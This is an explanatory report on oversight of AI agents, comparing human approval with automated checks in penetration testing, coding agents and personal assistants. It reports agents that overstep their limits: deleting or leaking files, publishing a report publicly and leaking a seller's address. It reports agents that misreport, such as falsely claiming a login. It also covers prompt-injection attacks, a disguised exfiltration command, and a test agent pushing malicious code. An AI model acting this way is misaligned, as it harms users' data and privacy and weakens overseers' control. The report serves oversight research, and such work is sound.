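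The agents' main weakness was false alarms. About 97% of the professionals' findings were valid, compared with 68% for the two versions of ARTEMIS together. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed the mistake at once. Unlike a contest flag, a reported flaw on a real network needs someone to check it.

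People and agents also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed in a system with a graphical interface. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that none of the professionals found. The professionals had given up on the server because modern browsers wouldn't load its page.

When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It had more trouble noticing where to look than doing the technical work, so occasional human guidance should help. But the researchers already knew where the flaws were, and a person guiding an agent through an unfamiliar network would sometimes point it in the wrong direction.

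Lin and colleagues did not test professionals working with ARTEMIS, but someone watched the agents throughout and could stop them. No agent went outside the permitted machines.

### Stronger models and live opponents

Agents have improved a great deal since these comparisons. In April 2026, RAND gave the problems from its trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person supervising it gave simple instructions and dealt with programs that had frozen.

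RAND's results don't establish that the people in the original trial had held the AI back, because RAND had changed both the models and the way they worked, from chatbots to an agent that could act by itself. The university contest kept the models the same, so it is better evidence on whether people hold AI back.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve 39% of the hard problems in Irregular's test, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any problems in the hardest category. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the company Tenzai used AI to win a three-month contest to find flaws in live networks.

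In December, AISI published results from a simulated company network with much stronger protections than its earlier tests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Human help could not have raised that success rate, but it might have made the runs faster or cheaper. AISI suggested that human steering could improve the results but did not measure its effect.

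The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The result is therefore stronger evidence about AI's ability to attack a network than about whether AI alone could protect a company's data.

The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition came closer to testing defence. In April 2026, ten teams of eight students and one team of up to 32 AI agents defended computer networks against professional hackers, losing points when the attackers stole data. Anthropic, which had arranged the AI team's entry, gave it little help, and it finished seventh out of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

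The ranking doesn't compare the teams under equal conditions, because two of the attackers concentrated on the AI team while the others attacked the students. Those two relied heavily on AI agents, sometimes leaving them to work while they went out for lunch, but they gave the agents narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes. Another attacker's agent had decided to install a piece of malicious software on his own computer to learn about it.

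## Human approval and automated checks of a coding agent's commands

Coding agents can act in ways their users never intended. They write and test programs by running commands on the user's machine, where they can usually open whatever the user can. A single session may involve hundreds of commands.

Tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user to approve risky commands before they run, or leave that decision to a second AI system. Anthropic has scored people and its AI check on the same dangerous commands. Its figures show how AI acting alone compares with human approval, and what the two would have caught together.

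### How agents destroy and leak data

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent act without asking.) In 207 of the reports, harm had occurred or someone had demonstrated an attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of those cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords or access keys in 17%. Where the reports gave the outcome, users permanently lost some or all of the data in 40% of cases.

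Many of the causes were ordinary. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home folder, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that folder. Another user told an agent to find a file in one project, but it searched the whole home folder. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

The reports probably undercount leaks, because users soon notice a missing file but may not notice a copied password, since the original is still there. In 8% of the cases with information on whether the affected user noticed, the user never did, and most of those cases involved theft of login details.

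Anthropic lists several reasons why an agent might do harm. It may go beyond what the user asked for, often in an effort to be helpful. It may misjudge a command's effect, for instance by treating a shared database as a test copy. An attacker may also have hidden instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection.

### What the user sees before approving

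Under manual approval, a form of human-in-the-loop oversight, the agent pauses and displays a command, and the user approves or rejects it. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files in its working folder freely but must ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

The user sees the command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts like this one contributed to 31 of the 290 reports. Human oversight failed more often because nobody reviewed the command than because someone misjudged it. In 80 reports, the action was approved automatically, often because the user had told the tool to stop asking.

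Automatic approval is also common among Claude Code users, so replacing manual approval with an AI check often removes very little human attention. By June 2026, about half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described its AI check, called auto mode, in a post of 25 March 2026. It works in steps:

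1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can usually reverse.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. This is a language model that first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick filter objects, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning it through, and either clears or blocks it.
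4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return the decision to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate scanner checks that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

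For almost every command, the AI acts alone. The user is consulted again after several of the agent's commands have been blocked, but uncertain cases are not referred to the user individually. A dangerous command that the classifier passes runs without anyone seeing it.

Anthropic's March tests used 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

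| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action stays blocked only if both stages flag it, so the second stage reduces false alarms but adds misses. It cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms and confirmed about 89% of the real overreach.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would trigger about one false alarm, and it would usually find another way to proceed. The 17% miss rate is less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

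In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not intend it to overwrite the project's history. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode missed most of the unsafe actions in an independent stress test built on deliberately ambiguous requests.

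OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly lets a separate reviewer agent answer approval requests in the user's place. OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of internal requests that users had also approved. The reviewer therefore seldom interrupts legitimate work, but the approved actions weren't necessarily safe, because the users may have approved them without looking.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

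The direct comparison with people comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran.

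The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
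| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or auto mode could have blocked a command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. If both had to agree to block it, they would have stopped only 137, or 13.0%. Adding the testers would have stopped six more dangerous commands than auto mode alone, but it would have required 1,053 people to answer prompts throughout their sessions.

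If the testers and auto mode had made independent errors, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught six, or 5.2%, and a shortfall that large would rarely happen by chance. The testers and auto mode seem to have had trouble with the same commands. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so a few harmless-looking ones could account for much of the overlap.

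The table also gives a reason to be careful about letting users overrule the classifier, since the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. The testers had no warning, and users would probably take more care if they knew that auto mode had blocked a command. But auto mode hands control back to the user after repeated blocks, when the agent may have been trying something dangerous. It would be useful to know how many dangerous commands users approve at that point.

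Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This measures approval fatigue in people, which Turan had only simulated.

Even when they were fresh, the testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands. They would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143 if they had kept up their early rate throughout, which would have narrowed the 794-command gap between them and auto mode by only 36. Shorter sessions might help a little, but most of the problem was there from the start.

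Even the effect of fatigue is uncertain, because Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic ran the study with the research company's help and used it to explain why auto mode was becoming the default in its product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. Willison also notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

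The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose, so some may have approved commands that they would have rejected on their own computers. In a survey described below, 82.2% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful.

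Nobody knows how large either effect was, but people would have to block more than six times as many commands as they did to match auto mode. Higher stakes could plausibly double or triple the human catch rate, but they seem less likely to close the whole gap, at least for users who answer dozens of prompts a day.

The lack of a false-alarm comparison matters more for deciding which check is better overall. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, or how many auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts, but some of those rejections are probably justified. The 0.4% figure from March covers a different set of actions and an earlier version of auto mode. The experiment shows that auto mode catches far more dangerous commands than distracted people do, but not how much it interrupts work.

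The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the test is weaker evidence about the ambiguous requests where auto mode does worst. A person who knows what "clean up the PR" meant has an advantage over the classifier on such requests, but the testers could not use it because the dangerous command was unrelated to anything they had asked for.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is something like deleting records from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared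 with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These users had their own files at stake, which answers one objection to the experiment. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not flag sessions in the two modes at the same rate. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of those would contain severe harm. If they flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands trigger flags, 72 would. Auto mode would then have the lower percentage but more sessions with severe harm.

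Those counts are invented, and the true ones could favour auto mode even more than the published percentages do. To allow a comparison, Anthropic would need to report harmful sessions as a share of all sessions. The comparison could still mislead because users choose their own mode, and those who leave auto mode running overnight are probably doing different work from those who approve each step.

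### Why people click "approve"

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. By itself this is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a user who rejected every dangerous prompt and no others would approve 99% of all prompts. Surveys give a better idea of what people are doing when they approve.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. While 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher because respondents were reporting their own habits.

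Interviewees said they checked commands less carefully because of familiar requests, too many prompts and tight deadlines. One stopped caring after the agent had asked for similar permissions many times. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which removes much of the speed that makes an agent worth using. Some relaxed because they trusted the tool or because it was working in an isolated environment. These can be sensible reasons for checking less, but the habit of checking harmless commands less carefully also carries over to the rare dangerous one.

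In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a command that was both dangerous and unexpected. Practitioners who say they check such requests carefully may overestimate how often they notice them.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that chance could explain. The most common type was requests to use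 the internet, outside services or connected tools, which 36% of developers often approved without close review even though data can leave the machine through them.

Code review cannot make up for this. If an agent sends a customer list to a website while fixing a bug, the finished code may show no sign of it.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may lead to incidents that people then know about, so the survey does not show that awareness makes developers less careful. It does suggest that further warnings about the dangers will not be enough to make them review closely. Developers of safety-critical systems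 also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed in a file, were less likely to approve requests involving secrets, personal data, production settings or destructive commands without checking them carefully. These developers may simply be more careful, but a diff also gives them something concrete to examine, unlike many permission prompts.

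### Reviewing a plan instead of each command

Claude Code can also ask the user to approve a plan before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and describe the work in terms users can compare with what they wanted.

The difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans, though it doesn't show that they catch more threats. A user may reject a plan because it is too complicated or uses the wrong software library. Anthropic has not reported how many rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones users approved.

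Still, people seem better suited to judging whether an agent has understood the task than to judging shell commands. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. In addition, 57% wanted the agent to stop and ask when instructions were ambiguous.

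Approving a plan can't replace checks on individual commands, because much of what goes wrong happens after the plan is approved. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. A person who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect Claude to try publishing it.

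### What only the user knows

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that humans must be involved because a user's request rarely contains everything needed to judge an action. An agent may not know whether a database is live or whether the user has a backup, and a more capable model cannot recover facts that nobody gave it. They also report that of 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent was working, and none relied on an AI system alone to judge safety.

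Industry practice has changed since then, and auto mode is now the default in most versions of Claude Code. The argument about missing information has held up better, because it describes auto mode's errors in March quite well. The classifier could identify a destructive command but could not determine whether the user wanted it.

A person can supply the missing facts in advance instead of approving every command. By default, Anthropic's classifier trusts only the working folder and the online copies of the project already linked to it. It treats sending code to another company repository as a possible leak until the user or an administrator adds that destination to the settings. Someone who knows the company's systems can make that decision once, whereas with prompts every engineer would have to answer the same question repeatedly.

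In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of Claude's actions in high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Its documentation still recommends manual mode for sensitive work. The experiment gives little support to this advice if users just click through the usual prompts, since even the fresh testers blocked only about 17% of clearly dangerous commands.

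The case for human approval is stronger when review is rare and the reviewer knows the system. Claude Code lets users require approval for particular tools in every mode, including auto mode. An engineer could let the agent edit and test code for hours and be asked to approve only a change to the live database. That engineer would have more at stake than the testers did and would have knowledge that the classifier lacks. Nobody has measured how well people review commands under those conditions, so the case rests on the severity of a mistake and on the plausible assumption that people check more carefully when the stakes are high.

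### Commands that hide what they do

Willison describes an attack that might get past both checks. An outside software package includes instructions to download some model files before running its tests, using a malicious tool that sends out all the data it can reach. The tool's name sounds routine and the command fits the task, so the user has little reason to refuse it. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it either, so a second check adds little protection here, as with the encrypted patient list.

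Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection attacks in 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models themselves provided nearly all the resistance. Apollo Research tested the classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

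Zhong and colleagues propose checking effects instead of commands. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area, then shows the user which files the agent added, altered or deleted. The user decides once, at the end, whether to keep the changes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes remained in the temporary area, where a user could still reject them, although the test does not show that a user would notice them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions.

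This works for overwritten and deleted files but not for leaks, because nobody can take back a password once it has left the machine. YoloFS therefore asks the user before letting an agent read sensitive files, whichever command tries to open them. If a build script tries to read the user's private login key, the user sees a request to read that key instead of an ordinary build command. Willison would go further and run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm, so that a wrong approval by a person or an AI would do less damage.

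## Supervising a personal assistant that can read, send and delete

Personal assistants such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots let people who have never written a command use AI agents. They can read and reply to a user's messages, buy things and delete files, sometimes while the user is doing something else. Their requests for approval are easier to judge than a programmer's shell commands, since anyone can understand "post publicly that you're going traveling". But these users rarely have a security team, and their inboxes also hold what friends and relatives wrote in confidence.

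In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews technology in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent, Muse, sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, all without Robb's knowledge. He had chosen "always allow" when connecting Muse to his Marketplace profile, which included his pickup address, but had assumed it would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address.

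In this case, Muse never made a bad request for anyone to approve. Robb had made a single decision in advance, and it covered more than he realised. Clearer instructions might not have helped, since Muse also told another buyer that Robb might accept $100 less than the minimum he had set.

### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared having users approve every action with two designs that prompt them less often. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through the same simulated day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans.

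The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, and reading bank transactions and private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient, under one of three designs:

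- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people used an assistant whose actions an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, had screened beforehand. Eight actions ran automatically, and the other ten went to the person.
- 35 people first wrote their own standing rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time, ran automatically.

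| Design | Overreach blocked | Required actions completed | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 59.6% | 94.1% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| AI screens and escalates | 53.9% | 96.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | At most 97.1% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Yan reports that completion remained high with users' own rules. "Never" rules blocked 11 of that group's 385 required actions, so completion was at most 97.1%. It would be lower if participants denied other actions when asked.

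After statistical adjustment, users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than AI screening (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap of about six points between requiring approval and AI screening could easily be chance in groups this small.

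Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a company that judged its assistant's permission settings by customer satisfaction would not have noticed that one design let through much more than the others.

### Why the users' own rules protected least

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the group's 245 overreach actions, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and participants were prompted to decide on the other 199. They approved 133 of those, or 66.8%. People who decided on every request individually approved 40.3% of the same kinds of request, and those with AI screening approved 46.1%.

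Nearly all the lost protection came from how people answered the assistant's prompts, rather than from the rules themselves. If this group had approved prompts at the 40.3% rate, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the group that reviewed everything.

Yan's data do not show why this group said yes so often. Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the group answered fewer prompts than the one that reviewed everything. Some of the gap may exist because the strictest people had chosen "never", which left more lenient people to answer the prompts, but this can't explain all of it. Even if every overreach action that didn't reach a prompt counted as a refusal, the group would have approved 54%. Writing rules may have made people feel that any request still reaching them had already passed a check, but nobody asked them about this.

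More decisive rules would have helped with private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them without preventing any required work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. If all 35 had chosen it and changed nothing else, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 39.6%. However, participants could not know in advance that both actions would be overreach, and many people would want an assistant to be able to look up a message for them.

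In the other three categories, "never" would have been too broad. Choosing it for everything would have stopped all seven overreach actions but allowed only five of the 11 required ones, because sending a requested invitation and posting about the trip belong to the same category. Yan suggests that an assistant could offer narrower rules based on past approvals, such as allowing messages to one colleague but still asking about new recipients. For actions the user can reverse, the assistant could replace the prompt with a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels.

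An approval that lowers the blocking rate may not be a security failure. A user is entitled to decide to buy travel insurance even if it was not part of the task. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, which also hardly seems a security failure. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether an assistant should ever do things such as reading their private messages uninvited. People in the rules group later approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had said it should never take. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may have approved the actions without considering them.

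### What the AI's screening would have done alone

None of the three groups tested AI acting alone, but its result can be calculated from the paper's data because the AI made one fixed decision about each action. It escalated all seven overreach actions and three required ones: moving an obvious promotional email to the trash, booking a $35 ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary. If the system had blocked all ten, it would have stopped every overreach but completed only eight of the 11 required actions.

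| What happens to the ten escalated actions | Overreach blocked | Required actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides each one (tested) | 53.9% | 96.9% |
| The system blocks them all (calculated) | 100% | 72.7% |
| The system blocks those that send, publish or read private data, and a person decides the rest (calculated) | 82.1% | 96.9% |

People helped by approving, on average, about 2.7 of the three required actions that the AI had held up, but they also let through 3.2 of the seven overreach actions. With actions of each kind weighted equally, their review was worthwhile only if losing a required action was at least 1.2 times as bad as allowing an overreach.

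Some actions mattered more than others. A promotional email left in the inbox is harmless, but losing a ride booked for 6 a.m. could mean missing a flight. Most users would probably want the assistant to ask about that ride. For data protection, though, the review did more harm than good. With AI screening, people approved 43% of requests to read private messages and 41% of requests to read bank transactions, and the AI had not held up any required action of that kind.

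The last row of the table uses this pattern. The AI had let every required message through, so every action it escalated over sending, publishing or private data was overreach. Blocking those actions automatically and asking people only about spending and deletion would keep human review where it was useful and cut the prompts per person from ten to six. This split looks good partly because it was chosen after seeing the answers, and it assumes that people would have answered the remaining prompts the same way, so it would need testing on new tasks.

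The AI caught all seven overreaches, but with so few cases its true miss rate could still be as high as about 35%. These overreaches were plainly outside the request, and no attacker had disguised them. But auto mode missed most unsafe actions in a test built on ambiguous requests. The AI could also only allow an action or escalate it, and a system that had to block actions outright might have held up fewer.

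Yan was the study's only author, although the plan was registered in advance. Participants spent about 11 minutes on a scripted day and, like Anthropic's testers, had nothing of their own at stake. Recruitment was random at first, but later recruits all went into the rules group and made up 19 of its 35 members. Without them, the result was much the same, with rules blocking 25 points less overreach than approving everything (9.8 to 40.2).

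The rules were also easier to apply in the experiment than in real use, because Yan had assigned each action to its category by hand. A working assistant needs software to recognise which tools spend, send or delete. In a separate test, a classifier built for this purpose let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped and mistakenly blocked 4% of other tools.

### Prompts that show an action's consequence

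Yan's participants could judge each request from its description, but some requests look dangerous only to someone who knows what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so the user has no visible reason to refuse.

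The proposed prompt quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and includes a statement that the file contains raw invoice rows. That statement comes from software that tracks where each file's contents originated, not from the agent's own account. The user can check it by opening the record of the earlier steps.

For a test published in November 2026, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each of the four groups of 20 saw a different kind of prompt:

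| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The benefit of organising those facts around the consequence is less certain. In an exploratory analysis, the adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The new prompt made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30.

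Better prompts also took longer to read. At 33 seconds each, reviewing the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day would have taken about ten minutes instead of just over two. Such prompts therefore suit a few consequential decisions better than many routine ones. They might also help less in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare.

The tracking software can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested two small language models as agents, each on 120 tasks containing an attack. Blocking reduced the number of tasks in which an unsafe action took effect from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also caused each agent to complete four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The tracker does not use a language model, so this is automation acting alone, and the only AI involved is the agent it supervises.

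In a separate check of 120 unsafe and 120 harmless requests, the tracker missed seven unsafe ones, flagged five harmless ones and could not classify eight others. The volunteers had approved 24.2% of unsafe requests even with the best prompt, but they judged different cases, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Hossain and colleagues suggest asking people only about requests that the tracker cannot classify, which would have meant eight prompts in 240. Nobody has tested how well people would answer those eight.

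The tracker needs a complete record of what the agent has done. When part of the record was missing and the tracker blocked everything it could not check, the agent finished only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Many consumer assistants work across services run by different companies, which makes a complete record hard to get.

### Predicting what a person would agree to share

An assistant could ask for permission less often if it knew what the user would answer. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people online and asked which personal details an assistant should share with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. Participants could answer yes or no, either permanently or for that occasion only.

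The system gives a language model the person's earlier answers and some details about them, such as their age range and how much they value privacy. It also provides predictions based on people with similar answers, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers liked. The model then predicts whether this person would share the new item and rates its confidence in that prediction.

The predictor got 85.1% of answers right. It would have shared 15.2% of the items that people wanted withheld, and withheld 14.8% of those they were willing to share. Always sharing would have been right 69% of the time, because most answers were yes. With no earlier answers from the person, the predictor was right only 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always sharing. Having the person's answers about one to four tasks raised this to 77.7%.

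Restricting the system to confident predictions increased its accuracy to 94.4%, or about one error in 18, but these predictions covered only 25.9% of requests. The user would still have to decide on the rest.

These figures cover only the answers that people made permanent. More than half of all answers applied to a single occasion and were not scored. People were presumably least settled on those decisions, so accuracy across everything an assistant might ask could be lower.

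Accuracy also varied with the kind of data. It was 100% for fitness goals and 59.1% for payment details. Most errors on payment details were on the safe side, as the system would have withheld 87.5% of the payment details that people were willing to share. This would annoy a user trying to buy something, but it would not expose the card number.

More basically, people's own choices are a poor standard for security. A quarter of the sharing questions in Wu and colleagues' study included details that the tools did not need. When participants believed such details were necessary, they agreed to share them 78% of the time, and only 3% of participants never shared more than a tool needed. A system that perfectly predicted users' choices would repeat these mistakes. Preventing them requires a check, independent of the user's preferences, on whether the tool needs the data.

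### The range of permission designs

Prediction is one of many approaches covered in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The proposals differ first in where their rules come from. Six let users write the rules in ordinary language, and five others infer them from the user's request or the situation. Some offer fixed choices, as phones do, and one lets users write the rules as program code.

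Twelve of the systems enforce their rules through ordinary code or the user's own decision. Others use AI to judge whether an action complies, or to write the code that checks it, which leaves the check open to mistakes and prompt injection. A rule that the user wrote carefully may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

*AC4A* (2026) shows how a system might produce the narrower rules that Yan's participants lacked. A user types something like "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule", and AI turns this into a formal permission that the user can check and change before it takes effect. If the agent later needs more access, the system shows which permission is missing. However, permissions can overlap, so a user who removes one has to notice whether another still allows the same access.

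Being able to change a rule matters because people discover what it covers only after the agent has used it, as Robb did. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. The commercial agents were generally better at this. One exception was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, which offered no way within the app to permanently withdraw access to a folder when Michael and Roesner tried the agents in May and June 2026.

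The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly for permission or to let an AI decide and give the user little control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting covered both actions that a person had to approve and actions that the AI took alone. The other settings for each tool were "Always allow" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Michael and Roesner saw the chatbot create an email draft without asking, and the underlying request was tagged as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by removing access to the tool. A draft does little harm by itself, but an organisation that chose "Needs approval" to maintain human oversight would have been relying on AI acting alone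 for some actions without knowing which.

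## Malicious code from an AI agent, refused by a human maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent taking a test tried to get malicious code into a real program, and the people who stopped it did not know about the test. Yan had scripted the assistant's overreach, and Anthropic's testers never ran a dangerous command, so the mistakes in those cases did no damage.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running that test and published an account of it, *Incident Report* (2026), on 4 August. The agent was acting alone, but changes to the software project it attacked needed approval from a human maintainer, the person who runs the project.

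### How the agent left the exercise

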